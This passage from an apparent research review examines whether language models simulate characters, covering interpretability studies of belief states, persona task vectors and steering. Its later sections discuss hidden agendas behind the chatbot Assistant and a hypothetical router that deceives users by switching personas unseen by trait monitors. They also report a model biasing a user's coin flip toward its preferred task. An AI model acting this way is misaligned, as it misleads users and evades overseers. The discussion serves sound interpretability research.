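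Nardo might reply that the distinction is empty. *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y* argues that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which one a machine is "really doing". One task reduces to another if anyone with a machine for the second could use it to do the first with little extra work. On this view, there is no further fact about whether a model simulates characters or merely predicts text.

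But the criterion seems to allow for a difference here. If you had a machine that worked out what each of a thousand characters would say, you could easily average the results to predict the text. If you only had the predictor, you would have to run it about a thousand times, once with each character's prompt, to learn what they would all say. That takes a lot of extra computation, so the two tasks don't reduce to each other.

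A commenter on the post raised a more practical objection, using the example of the game engine Godot, which produces convincing scenes with shortcuts that don't follow the physics of light. This hardly matters for ordinary scenes, but anyone who treats Godot as a simulation of light will make bad predictions about odd reflective materials. Nardo agreed that every such description fails in extreme conditions. But any similar shortcuts in a language model could matter straight away to someone who wants to edit its activations, because an edit may change one part of the computation and leave the others alone.

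Suppose the hostile guard doubts the passport photo and the friendly guard knows the traveller's mother. If the network is running both simulations, its activations before the guard's first word should contain both reasons, each tied to its own guard. A researcher could then edit the activations so that the hostile guard doubts the visa instead. When she samples many continuations, the hostile guards should complain about the visa, the friendly guards should still mention the mother, and the proportion of hostile to friendly guards should stay the same.

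If the network computes the guard's objection only after the word "This" has appeared, then before that it had just given some probability to his first word, without simulating him in any detail.

Shanahan and colleagues write of an infinity of characters. We can rule out the literal version of this claim without an experiment, because a network does only a limited amount of computation for each token and so can't simulate every possible character in full. They also write that only a tiny subset of the characters has a probability much above zero at any time, so a network might manage to simulate a few likely characters separately, or many characters that share most of the computation. The more computation the characters share, the harder it is to say where one simulation ends and another begins.

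## Has a mixture of characters been found in activations?

In small networks trained on artificial data, researchers have found the weights a network gives to several alternatives, and have changed its predictions by changing those weights. They know which weights to look for because they made the data. Nobody knows the correct weights for the characters in a large language model, so the evidence there is harder to interpret. Some activations shift toward one persona as evidence for it builds up, but they could be a record of who is probably speaking or something simpler, such as a running summary of what the speaker has said.

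### Beliefs about a hidden process

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with hidden states. One example process cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is. Suppose the first two digits are 1 and 0. If the 1 was part of the fixed pattern, the 0 was the random digit and another 0 comes next. If the 1 was the random digit, the 0 was part of the pattern and a 1 comes next. The two cases are equally likely. The reader's probabilities for the possible positions make up a *belief state*, which Bayes' rule updates after each digit.

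A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next token. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before the reader has seen anything and after the reader has seen 1 followed by 0. But one more digit reveals the position in the cycle only in the second case.

The main experiment used a process with three hidden states. A belief state is then three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The correct belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict these belief states from the 64 numbers in the network's residual stream, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. The regression also worked when they fitted it on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences,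 every prediction fell at the centre of the triangle.

In this process, though, belief states that are far apart also give different next-token predictions, so a network that represented only its predictions might have produced the same picture. Another process avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept distinctions that don't affect the next token but do affect later ones. No single layer contained all these distinctions, and the regression worked only on the activations of every layer together.

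These processes had no more than five hidden states. Shai and colleagues showed that the belief states are present in the activations, but did not test how the networks update them. They also mention a transformer with hand-set parameters that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so good prediction doesn't guarantee that a regression will find the belief states.

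The theory behind this work suggests one answer to the problem of many possible casts of characters. Infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent beliefs about the states of the smallest one. For a language model, this would pick out an objective set of hidden states, but they might not look much like people, since the model would have to infer both who is writing and what state that person is currently in. Anyone who found belief states in a language model would still have to show which part of them, if any, corresponded to a character.

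### Changing the weights

Yan and colleagues tested whether networks use such weights. They trained some small transformers on sequences from three biased dice and others on sequences from three Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends on the token before it. In their formula for the network's state, each die or chain has its own vector, called a *task vector*. They estimated the weights partway through a new sequence by finding the combination of task vectors closest to the network's state.

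These weights closely tracked the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. In one layer of the Markov-chain network, they explained 98 per cent of the variation in those probabilities, compared with 16 per cent when random vectors replaced the task vectors. The fit to the network's state is less informative. The full formula, which also includes an overall average and a term for the latest token, explained 90 per cent of the variation in the state with the task vectors, but still 58 per cent with random ones.

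In the steering test, Yan and colleagues picked target weights at random, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and replaced the network's own combination of task vectors with one that had those weights. They left the rest of the state unchanged and let the network finish its prediction. If the network uses the weights, its prediction should match a mixture of the three sources in those proportions. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Steering reduced the divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains.

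Several controls for the Markov chains support the result. Steering with random vectors of the same length left the divergence almost unchanged, at 0.22. Swapping two of the task vectors kept the altered states in the same plane but gave a divergence of 0.14, so it matters which vector goes with which chain. Steering all the way to the chain with the largest target weight gave 0.09, which suggests that the network also used the weights on the less likely chains.

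The division into three seems to exist in the network and not only in the researchers' description of it. A clustering method recovered the same task vectors without information about which chain had produced each sequence, and steering with them worked equally well. The method still required the number of clusters, three, as an input. With that qualification, these small networks pass all four tests for an internal counterpart.

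Language models learn from far more than three sources, and the number seems to matter. Yan and colleagues also trained networks on three common tasks and up to 1,024 rare ones, which together made up a tenth of the training data. With more rare tasks, the networks relied less on weighing known tasks and more on statistics of the current sequence, which they stored in a nearly separate set of directions. Suppressing those directions in the dice network removed 96 per cent of what it gained from context on unfamiliar dice, but only 4 per cent on the common ones. Suppressing the task vectors had roughly the opposite effect.

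The shift happened mainly because each rare task had so little data. When the researchers kept the amount of data per task fixed, the shift didn't occur with up to 256 rare tasks. By analogy, a language model might keep weights for characters who appear constantly in its training data, such as Sherlock Holmes, but imitate an obscure forum user from the statistics of the conversation.

### Searching in pretrained models

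Yan and colleagues then looked for task vectors in twelve pretrained language models. They gave each model a list of word pairs that illustrated a task, such as translating from English to French or finding an antonym. After one example, the largest of five weights was the one for the right task about as often as expected by chance. After four examples, it was the right one at least 97 per cent of the time. States for unnatural tasks, such as spelling the answer backwards, lay mostly outside the space of the task vectors, except in Gemma-3-4B, where the familiar and unnatural tasks overlapped. This is good evidence that the method works on real models, but a mixture has little uncertainty left to represent once the right task is obvious.

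*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches without choosing the tasks in advance. It splits a pretrained model's activations into many features, groups related ones, and checks whether their joint activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as belief states would. But a triangle can appear without any mixture. If one feature is active for cold speakers, another for cordial speakers and a third for warm ones, together they could span a triangle just by covering different ranges of a single quantity, warmth. The paper calls such cases "tiling artifacts". Only one group of features had support from both prediction and causal intervention.

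*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable with eight states in otherwise natural-looking text, so the correct answer is still known. A control also inferred the belief state fairly well, because each token carried some evidence and enough tokens together identified the state. Reading the belief state accurately therefore doesn't show that a network carries a belief forward and updates it, since the network could be working out the state afresh from the recent text. Similarly, a long list of statements by a psychopath gives plenty of evidence about the speaker to anything that can read the list.

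### A single belief about a persona

Researchers often describe personas as a mixture without looking inside the model. For example, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats a pretrained model's output as a mixture over the writer's unseen states, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) went further in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by asking how examples and steering combine to bring out a persona.

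The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes or no when asked whether it would make a given statement. All the answers in a prompt fitted one persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then asked the model about a new statement and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. In some runs they also steered the model with a vector for the persona, built in much the same way as a persona vector.

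Their equation treats examples and steering as two ways of changing the log-odds of the persona, which are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here *m* is the steering strength, *N* is the number of examples, and *b* is the log-odds without either. The constants *a* and γ set how much steering and the examples count, respectively, and α makes each further example count for less. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior and the examples supply evidence.

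Suppose, using invented figures, that *b* is −4, *a* and γ are both 1, and α is 0.5. Without steering, the persona's probability is 2 per cent with no examples, 12 per cent with four, 50 per cent with 16 and 88 per cent with 36. Steering at strength 1 lowers the number of examples needed for a probability of 50 per cent from 16 to nine. The behaviour changes slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and steering moves the point at which it changes.

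Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants without some of the steering strengths, then predicted the model's answers at the strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas. They also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

The fit is impressive, but it doesn't show that the network stores a probability for the persona. Bigelow and colleagues infer the belief from the answers by assuming that the persona's probability equals the probability of an answer that fits it. Carla, who is swayed by her own answers, would also produce an S-shaped curve, because her running score adds up in the same way as log-odds, so one speaker who grows steadily more psychopathic would fit the equation too. α also describes a departure from the simplest Bayesian account,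 in which every example is independent evidence and adds the same amount to the log-odds.

The equation also distinguishes only the persona from everything else, so it can't show whether a model gives separate weights to several characters. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and the relationship no longer held when the steering was too strong. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

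### Three personas in Llama

Yan and colleagues looked for separate weights using the same model and the same collection of personas. They chose psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness, the three most distinct of the five personas they had measured. Each prompt listed first-person statements from one persona, such as "I have what it takes to get to the top", and ended with the line "Another statement about myself:". They measured the activations at the last token of that line, before the model had written anything. They tested the task vectors on statements they hadn't used to build them.

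When all the statements came from the psychopathy persona, the weights changed as follows:

| Statements | Psychopathy | Science | Agreeableness | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

The other two personas gave similar results, with final weights of 1.04 for science and 0.90 for agreeableness. Results were also similar in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some weights fall slightly outside the 0 to 1 range because this fit only required them to add up to 1.

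The starting value of one third holds "by construction", as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Before fitting the weights, they subtracted the average state for the three personas at the same number of statements. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so the subtraction leaves zero, and the only weights that give zero are one third each. The same subtraction forces each persona's weight to average one third across the three kinds of prompt, however many statements they contain. If Llama's default is an agreeable speaker, as one might guess of a chat model, these weights can't reveal it.

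The last column of the table is a greater concern. It gives the share of the remaining variation that lies in the plane of the three task vectors. After 16 statements, the weight on psychopathy is 0.60, but the plane accounts for only 16 per cent of the state's difference from the average. The rest might come from the topics of those statements, from other possible speakers, or from aspects of the persona that the task vectors don't capture.

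The weights also move more slowly than expected for a Bayesian reader considering only these three personas. Suppose each statement is twice as likely to come from the right persona as from either of the others. After four statements, the right persona should have a weight of 16/18, or 0.89. A weight of only 0.60 after 16 statements would fit if each statement were about 7 per cent more likely to come from the right persona, but statements like "I don't really care what others think about me" are surely stronger evidence than that.

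In another test, Yan and colleagues mixed statements about psychopathy and science in 32-statement prompts. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the fraction of psychopathy statements (correlation 0.985). They take this as a sign that the weights are graded and don't switch entirely to one persona. But a Bayesian reader deciding which of two people wrote the whole list would nearly always put almost all the weight on one of them. With 24 psychopathy statements and eight science statements, each favouring its own persona by two to one, that reader's weight on psychopathy should be above 0.999.

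A straight line is closer to what we would expect if the network summarised the content of the statements. Yan and colleagues point out that a single attention layer, which combines information from earlier tokens, could compute such a summary, and in Qwen the pattern was already visible after the first layer. A simple average wouldn't explain why the weight keeps growing as similar statements accumulate, so the network may track both the content of the statements and their number. Comparing the weights with a count of telltale words would help to show how much information the weights contain beyond that count.

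There is some evidence that the weights are related to behaviour. In a version with five personas and yes-or-no answers, the weight on the right persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7 as the examples accumulated. This weight had a correlation of 0.92 with the log-odds of an answer that fitted the persona. However, any two quantities that rise steadily with the number of examples will be strongly correlated.

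Yan and colleagues call the persona result qualitative, because nobody knows the correct probabilities for personas in a pretrained model. They leave the causal test, steering along the persona task vectors, to future work. Steering by Bigelow and colleagues provides part of this causal evidence, since it changed the same model's answers. But they made one persona more or less likely, and didn't set weights on several personas and check whether the output matched the corresponding mixture.

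### Several roles in one answer

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for several personas within a single piece of reasoning. They extracted persona vectors for eight problem-solving roles, including a planner, an explorer, a verifier and an arbiter who commits to an answer. They then projected the activations of four open models onto all eight vectors at every token as the models worked through multiple-choice questions. They call the resulting readings, which rise and fall over the course of an answer, a *polylogue*.

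To compare these readings with the text, they had another language model label each paragraph with the role it expressed. For each paragraph, they ranked the eight roles by the strength of their readings. A paragraph scored 1 if the labelled role came first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The table compares the average score with those of two rankings that ignore the activations.

| Model | Persona vectors | Commonest roles first | Random order |
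|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B-v1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

In two of the four models, always guessing the most common roles worked better than reading the activations. A paragraph can involve both planning and checking, so a single label may understate how well the readings agree with the text. But the vectors may also be somewhat unspecific. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the explorer reading stayed high in the middle of answers, even though the text there contained almost no exploring. The eight vectors overlapped so much that they amounted to about two to four independent directions, and they predicted whether an answer was correct no better than random directions.

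Herrmann and colleagues also tried steering particular roles in particular paragraphs. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points in three models and fell from 53.0 to 38.5 per cent in Phi-4-reasoning. They tested 504 questions per model and reported no significance estimates, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

Even if the readings had agreed better with the text, they wouldn't have established a superposition of simulacra either. In a superposition, more weight on one simulacrum means less on the others. But one person can both plan and check, so evidence for the planner needn't be evidence against the verifier. Herrmann and colleagues say their term doesn't imply "discrete agents or voices".

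### A mixture or a moderate character?

A state exactly halfway between the task vectors for a hostile border guard and a friendly one could represent either two possible guards or a single guard whose temper is between theirs. The prompts that mix psychopathy and science show how easily these two cases can be confused. Someone who has made 16 statements of each kind is unlikely to be a pure example of either persona, and is more plausibly a psychopath who likes science. But the weights come out near one half each, and they would also do so if the speaker had to be one or the other.

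Distinguishing these cases would help a network predict later text, because they lead to different conversations even when they give the same probabilities for the next word. Shai and colleagues showed with a three-bit process that a network can represent such states differently. But the difference could lie outside the plane of the task vectors, in the large part of the state that the weights leave out.

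Steering could distinguish the two possibilities. A researcher would choose two guards who differ in several unrelated ways, such as a hostile one who talks about football and a friendly one who talks about his garden. She would write a prompt that fits both equally well and set the state at its last token halfway between their task vectors. She would sample a thousand conversations in which the traveller asks ten questions, and count the hostile replies in each conversation.

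She should change the state only at the prompt. If she held it at the midpoint throughout the conversation, she would keep erasing what the earlier replies had revealed about the guard. Each reply would then be a fresh draw with equal weights, so a mixture would look just like a moderate guard.

Suppose that the hostile guard gives a hostile reply 90 per cent of the time, the friendly guard 10 per cent and a moderate guard 50 per cent. The predictions are then:

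| Result | Mixture of two guards | One moderate guard |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of hostile replies | 50% | 50% |
| Conversations with 4 to 6 hostile replies | 1% | 66% |
| Conversations with at most 2 or at least 8 | 93% | 11% |
| Football and gardening | Football goes with hostility, gardening with friendliness | Neither topic goes with hostility or friendliness |

A split between hostile and friendly conversations would not be quite enough. Language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so a moderate guard who happens to start harshly might become harsher, as Carla does. The researcher needs two unsteered comparison prompts. One would state that a coin toss decided which of the two guards is on duty, and the other would describe a single guard of moderate temper. If the moderate guard's conversations stay near the middle while the steered ones split as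 they do after the coin toss, consistency is a poor explanation for the split. She should also repeat the edit with random vectors of the same length. If the steered replies are incoherent, the midpoint may be a state the model never normally reaches, and the result would support neither side.

The comparison prompts also allow a more demanding test. Averaged over many pairs of characters, the difference between the activations for "one or the other" and "one in between" might give a direction for uncertainty about who is speaking. If the model represents a mixture, shifting the moderate guard's activations along this direction should split his conversations into a hostile group and a friendly group, each with the matching interest in football or gardening, while average hostility stays the same. If the model represents only one guard whose temper can vary, the shift might make him harsh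 in one reply and kind in the next, but his conversations shouldn't separate into two consistent characters.

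## Is there a simulator apart from the characters it plays?

If a network assigns probabilities to a hostile guard and a friendly one, some part of its computation has to set those probabilities. That part might just follow the text, so that a frown in one line makes the hostile guard more likely in the next. But it could also favour one guard for a reason unrelated to the scene, such as that users chat for longer when he appears. Neither guard would have the aim of keeping users chatting, so if something in the network did, there would be more to the simulator than its characters.

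### A trivial reading and a substantive one

In one sense, the simulator is plainly distinct from its characters, and no measurement could show otherwise. The network is a large file of numbers, which is a different thing from any character it plays. When it writes a scene at a border crossing, the same file produces the guard, the traveller and the sign above the desk.

On the more interesting reading, the network contains a process that isn't part of any character. It would select which character speaks, or distort how any character behaves in ways the character's description doesn't call for.

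Janus and Shanahan could accept a selector that only follows the evidence in the text, because any good predictor needs something like one. But they deny that the simulator has goals. If researchers found a selector with a goal of its own, that would show that the simulator is separate from its characters but not neutral.

### Who might be behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues describe several views of what lies behind a chatbot's Assistant. These views differ mainly over where the Assistant's agency comes from, meaning roughly its preferences about the future and its ability to plan for them.

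On the *operating system* view, the network is a neutral engine and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. Post-training may alter the engine or add something simple, such as a filter for sexual content, but every goal still belongs to a character. On the *shoggoth* view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, the network has alien goals of its own, wears the Assistant as a mask, and might take the mask off in extreme circumstances.

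The *router* view lies in between. If developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged, the network might learn to change persona whenever a user seems bored. It would then end up searching for a persona that holds the user's attention, even if no persona wants attention. Such a router would be crude, and the chatbot would still behave like some character at any given moment.

Two more views hold that something human-like lies behind the Assistant. On the *actor* view, another persona plays the Assistant. A faithful actor never lets this show, but an unfaithful one may use the role for its own ends, like an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. On the *narrative* view, the network simulates a whole story that includes the Assistant, and the plot may lead the Assistant to act in ways it never planned, as happens to the main character of the television series *Breaking Bad*.

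Marks and colleagues present these views mostly through analogies. Inside the network, they would seem to predict roughly the following:

| View | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Weights on characters follow the text, and any sign of a goal belongs to a character |
| Router | Something that changes who speaks, and that responds to what training rewarded as well as to the text |
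| Actor | A second persona that stays much the same while the visible role changes |
| Narrative | Something that tracks the plot and affects events no character controls |
| Shoggoth | Goals that persist whoever is speaking, in a form unlike any character's |

A shoggoth would be the hardest to find, because most current methods start from traits that people can name. A faithful actor would be hard to detect from its text, since it would write exactly what the Assistant would.

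### Deception without a liar

A router could mislead users even if every character is honest. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case neither persona lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice isn't asked, but the user is still deceived.

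Activation along a persona vector for dishonesty should rise if Alice is lying. It might not change if Bob is speaking, so a developer who monitored only the characters' traits could miss the deception.

A follow-up question might expose the switch. If the user immediately asks who won the 2022 football World Cup, a lying Alice can answer but Bob can't. However, a router that switched back to Alice in time could answer too, and then a researcher would have to look for a brief change of persona in the activations around the word "Olympics". The example shows only that such a mechanism is possible, and Marks and colleagues don't report finding one.

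### A coin flip in the user's turn

One way to look for something behind the Assistant is to see what a chat model writes when the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model closed the quotation marks and continued with the settings of a Jupyter notebook, a kind of file for computer code, as though the request had been a line inside one. They say that such continuations generally look very much like a base model's, and take this as evidence against a strong shoggoth view. This evidence is fairly weak because they rely on their general experience and don't report a systematic comparison. A hidden goal also might not affect how a model continues a request for a poem about cats.

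They got a more surprising result from a prompt in which the user announces a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the Assistant is to work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice. If it lands tails, the Assistant is to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The prompt ends during the user's turn, just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the dice problem was among the tasks this model most preferred and the poisoning program among those it least preferred, but the model's preferences shouldn't affect how a user's coin lands.

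Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 prompts, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones. They put the preferred task on heads in half the prompts and on tails in the other half, so that any leaning toward the word "heads" would cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still gave a substantially higher probability to the preferred outcome, while its base model typically stayed near 50 per cent. The bias therefore seems to come from post-training, and it counts against the view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text.

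It leaves open what the bias belongs to. On a shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. On a narrative view, it has learned to predict worlds in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Defenders of the operating system view can cite "persona leakage", Marks and colleagues' term for post-training strengthening the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, including the user's lines.

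A broad tendency to steer away from dangerous text would also favour "heads" in the prompt about poison, and may be a simpler explanation. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered document about making anthrax, with no dialogue around it, the model changed the subject every time. Using two harmless tasks, one that the model tends to choose and one that it tends to avoid, would rule out this explanation.

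Activations could help test whether the bias comes from leakage. If it does, the Assistant's persona directions should be active just before the coin's result, and subtracting them should bring the probability back to about 50 per cent. If the bias survived, leakage through those directions would be a poor explanation. Replacing the user with an automatic log of coin flips would also help. If the leak works by giving the Assistant's tastes to other speakers, it should then mostly disappear, while a narrative that favours the Assistant should still bias the results.

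### How much does post-training add?

A router or a shoggoth that arose during post-training might leave new features in the network. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at a middle layer.

They used a *crosscoder*, which describes the activations of both models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a single strength on a given text but two directions, d_base and d_chat, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a feature is no use for rebuilding the base model's activations, the length of d_base should shrink to zero. Comparing the two lengths gives a score:

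Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A feature found only in the chat model scores 1, one found only in the base model scores 0, and one with equal lengths in both models scores ½.

Training penalises the standard crosscoder for long directions, so it may set d_base to zero for a feature that is present in the base model but weaker there. It can also rebuild a concept from one feature in the chat model and several others in the base model, and in both cases a concept the base model already had looks new in the chat model. Minder and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each supposedly chat-only direction helped to explain the base model's activations. One of these problems affected most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had labelled chat-only.

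A crosscoder that limits the number of active features, without penalising their length, largely avoided both problems. The chat-specific features it found concerned refusals, false information, personal questions to the model, and the markers that divide a chat into turns. According to Marks and colleagues, under 1 per cent of the features in this study were specific to post-training.

Such a small share fits the operating system view, but it is weak evidence about how much influence those features have. A single feature could act as a switch for a whole personality. A router could also work without any new features, by connecting the ones the base model already had for Alice, Bob and the Olympics in a new way. A list of features at one layer wouldn't show that connection.

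Gemma 2 2B is also a small model from 2024. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give agency outside the personas more opportunity to develop. However, they hadn't noticed personas becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training increased greatly.

### The Assistant behind other characters

*Many Are My Names* comes closest to finding separate parts for who is speaking and how they behave. It examines Gemma-3-4B-IT as the default Assistant, as one of four role-play characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and as the writer of a story. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many simpler features, to find candidates. They amplified and suppressed each candidate while the model answered twelve test prompts, and had another language model describe what changed. The second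 model's judgments of whether a reply showed the effect matched a human annotator's about 92 per cent of the time.

Fifteen features brought out the Assistant in some way. Four of them, all at the earliest of the three layers studied, changed who was speaking. When the researchers amplified one, the model stopped speaking as Poppy, a dog, and started to discuss how it would play one. Three of the four worked even after the character had replied. Six other features changed only the character's manner. For example, a janitor stayed in character but might keep asking whether he could help.

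This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the network used separate machinery to select a character and to represent its traits. But the first four features always brought in the same speaker. They might be part of the network's representation of the Assistant rather than a general selector, which should also be able to replace a janitor with a dog. The study didn't measure whether the replaced character's traits stayed the same underneath.

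Another pair of features is less closely tied to any one character. *Many Are My Names* links them to an "Immersive Simulation Mode", in which the model speaks as a character instead of describing one. The first was active in 8 per cent of the Assistant's samples, at least 90 per cent of each role-play character's, and every story users requested. The second was active in 4 per cent of the Assistant's samples and nearly all of the janitor's, robot's and dog's, but only 45 per cent of the English teacher's, perhaps because she most resembles the Assistant. Suppressing both features made the model sound like an Assistant attempting a role. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B was never active for the Assistant and almost always active for the role-play characters.

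This looks like a switch that belongs to no particular character, but the switch needn't have a purpose. It is usually on because the user has asked for a role or a story. It also came on in 23 per cent of the Assistant's samples where the user expressed stress, and the Assistant sometimes became oddly theatrical. The researchers don't claim that these features are necessary or sufficient for immersion.

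Other results from the study fit the actor view better, because the role-play characters kept many of the Assistant's features. A feature that makes the speaker validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the Assistant and all four characters. On average, the trait features were active in 82 per cent of samples for the Assistant and 57 per cent in role-play, but they were almost never active in stories. The Assistant may therefore be playing the role-play characters but not the characters in stories. However, the role-play prompts reused many of the emotional messages that users had sent to the Assistant, and the stories had no upset user to comfort. Some of the shared features may reflect only what anyone would say in reply to such messages.

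*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found signs of the Assistant behind other characters by asking them what they had written. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas. The researcher then showed the summaries to the model in each persona and asked whether it was the author. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with an average probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with an average of only 0.30. If the personas had claimed whatever resembled their own writing, the two figures should have been about the same.

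For the eight personas furthest from the Assistant, the best predictor of whether they would claim a text was a comparison with the Assistant. A persona tended to claim a text if the model was less uncertain about each next word when reading as that persona than as the Assistant. G. then tried each of the 22 other personas as the standard of comparison. For seven of the eight personas, the Assistant was among the best three of the 23 standards. These results are correlations, and G. didn't identify the mechanism, but they suggest that when a chat model plays a pirate, the pirate may be played by another character rather than a neutral engine.

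### What the model adds to every role

Researchers can also estimate the model's contribution from behaviour, by changing the character and the model separately. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the main characters from there. They describe a character's choice of action as a product of two factors:

π(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | c, h) × w(a | h)

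*a* is the action, *c* the character and *h* the story so far. The factor *q* measures how strongly the character calls for the action, and *w* measures how readily the model produces it in any role. Suppose that for a hostile guard, *q* is 0.8 for arresting a traveller and 0.2 for questioning her, while *w* is 0.2 for arresting and 0.8 for questioning. The products are equal, so the guard arrests her half the time.

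At each important decision, the researchers replaced the character's full description with just a name, location and memories, and had the model choose again. In about 75 per cent of the 2,824 decisions that passed their checks, this default choice was already within the range that the character's description supported. The description demonstrably changed how forcefully the character acted, while keeping the action within that range, in only 7 to 18 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The models still recalled their characters correctly. One character, Isolde, put her own supremacy above any moral restraint and stated this priority perfectly in every interview, but still made the same cautious choice as the model without her personality.

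Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far characters will go, but their evidence is mixed. Characters crossed a line, for example by violence or theft, 80 per cent of the time when the description called for it. They gave way only 67 per cent of the time when the description called for that, and otherwise acted more forcefully. Crossing a line is the top of the five-step scale, so characters can only miss it by being too mild. A general tendency toward the middle of the scale would explain these figures about as well as caution does.

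The endings are more suggestive. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. But another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran the world around the characters in every replay, so it may be part of the reason so few goals were achieved.

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) put different models on the same simulated social network and rotated which model played which persona. With two models in the network, the choice of model explained 10.2 per cent of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 8.6 per cent. With four models, the choice of model explained 31.7 per cent and the persona 5.6 per cent.

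A simple classifier could also tell which of five models had written a text from its words and letter patterns. It was right 92 per cent of the time, and it did nearly as well on personas it hadn't seen before. It identified the persona only 33 per cent of the time, but with 43 personas to choose from, that is about 14 times the rate expected from random guessing, compared with about 5 times for identifying the model.

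The models' writing habits seem to explain most of their effect on engagement. Once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for the style and length of the posts, knowing which model wrote a post added at most 1 per cent to the explained variation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments, and its most distinctive phrases included "audit trail" and "merkle root", a term from cryptography. If a model's characters all share some of its writing habits, the model has a style, which is much less than an agenda.

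So models distort the characters they play. It is less clear whether the distortion comes from something separate from any character, because every model in these two studies had been post-trained and the Assistant may have influenced each role. Base models would be a useful comparison, because if they showed the same pull toward the middle or the same verbal habits, the Assistant couldn't be responsible.

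### Does the distinction add anything to next-token prediction?

Some critics think this line of inquiry starts from a misleading picture. *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* lists several people who objected to Janus's essay, including Habryka, who called its core thesis wrong, and Turner, who warned that talk of "simulating stuff" can give a false sense of understanding. The deflationary objection is that we already know a base model predicts the next token, so calling it a simulator adds no information and may lead people to imagine little minds inside it.

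*You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* gives a case where the two descriptions seem to conflict. Someone asks a model to review a nonexistent film as a character known for honesty. If the model were simulating that character, we might expect him to admit that he has never heard of the film. Instead the model writes the review, as we would expect from a system that predicts what usually follows the heading of a review.

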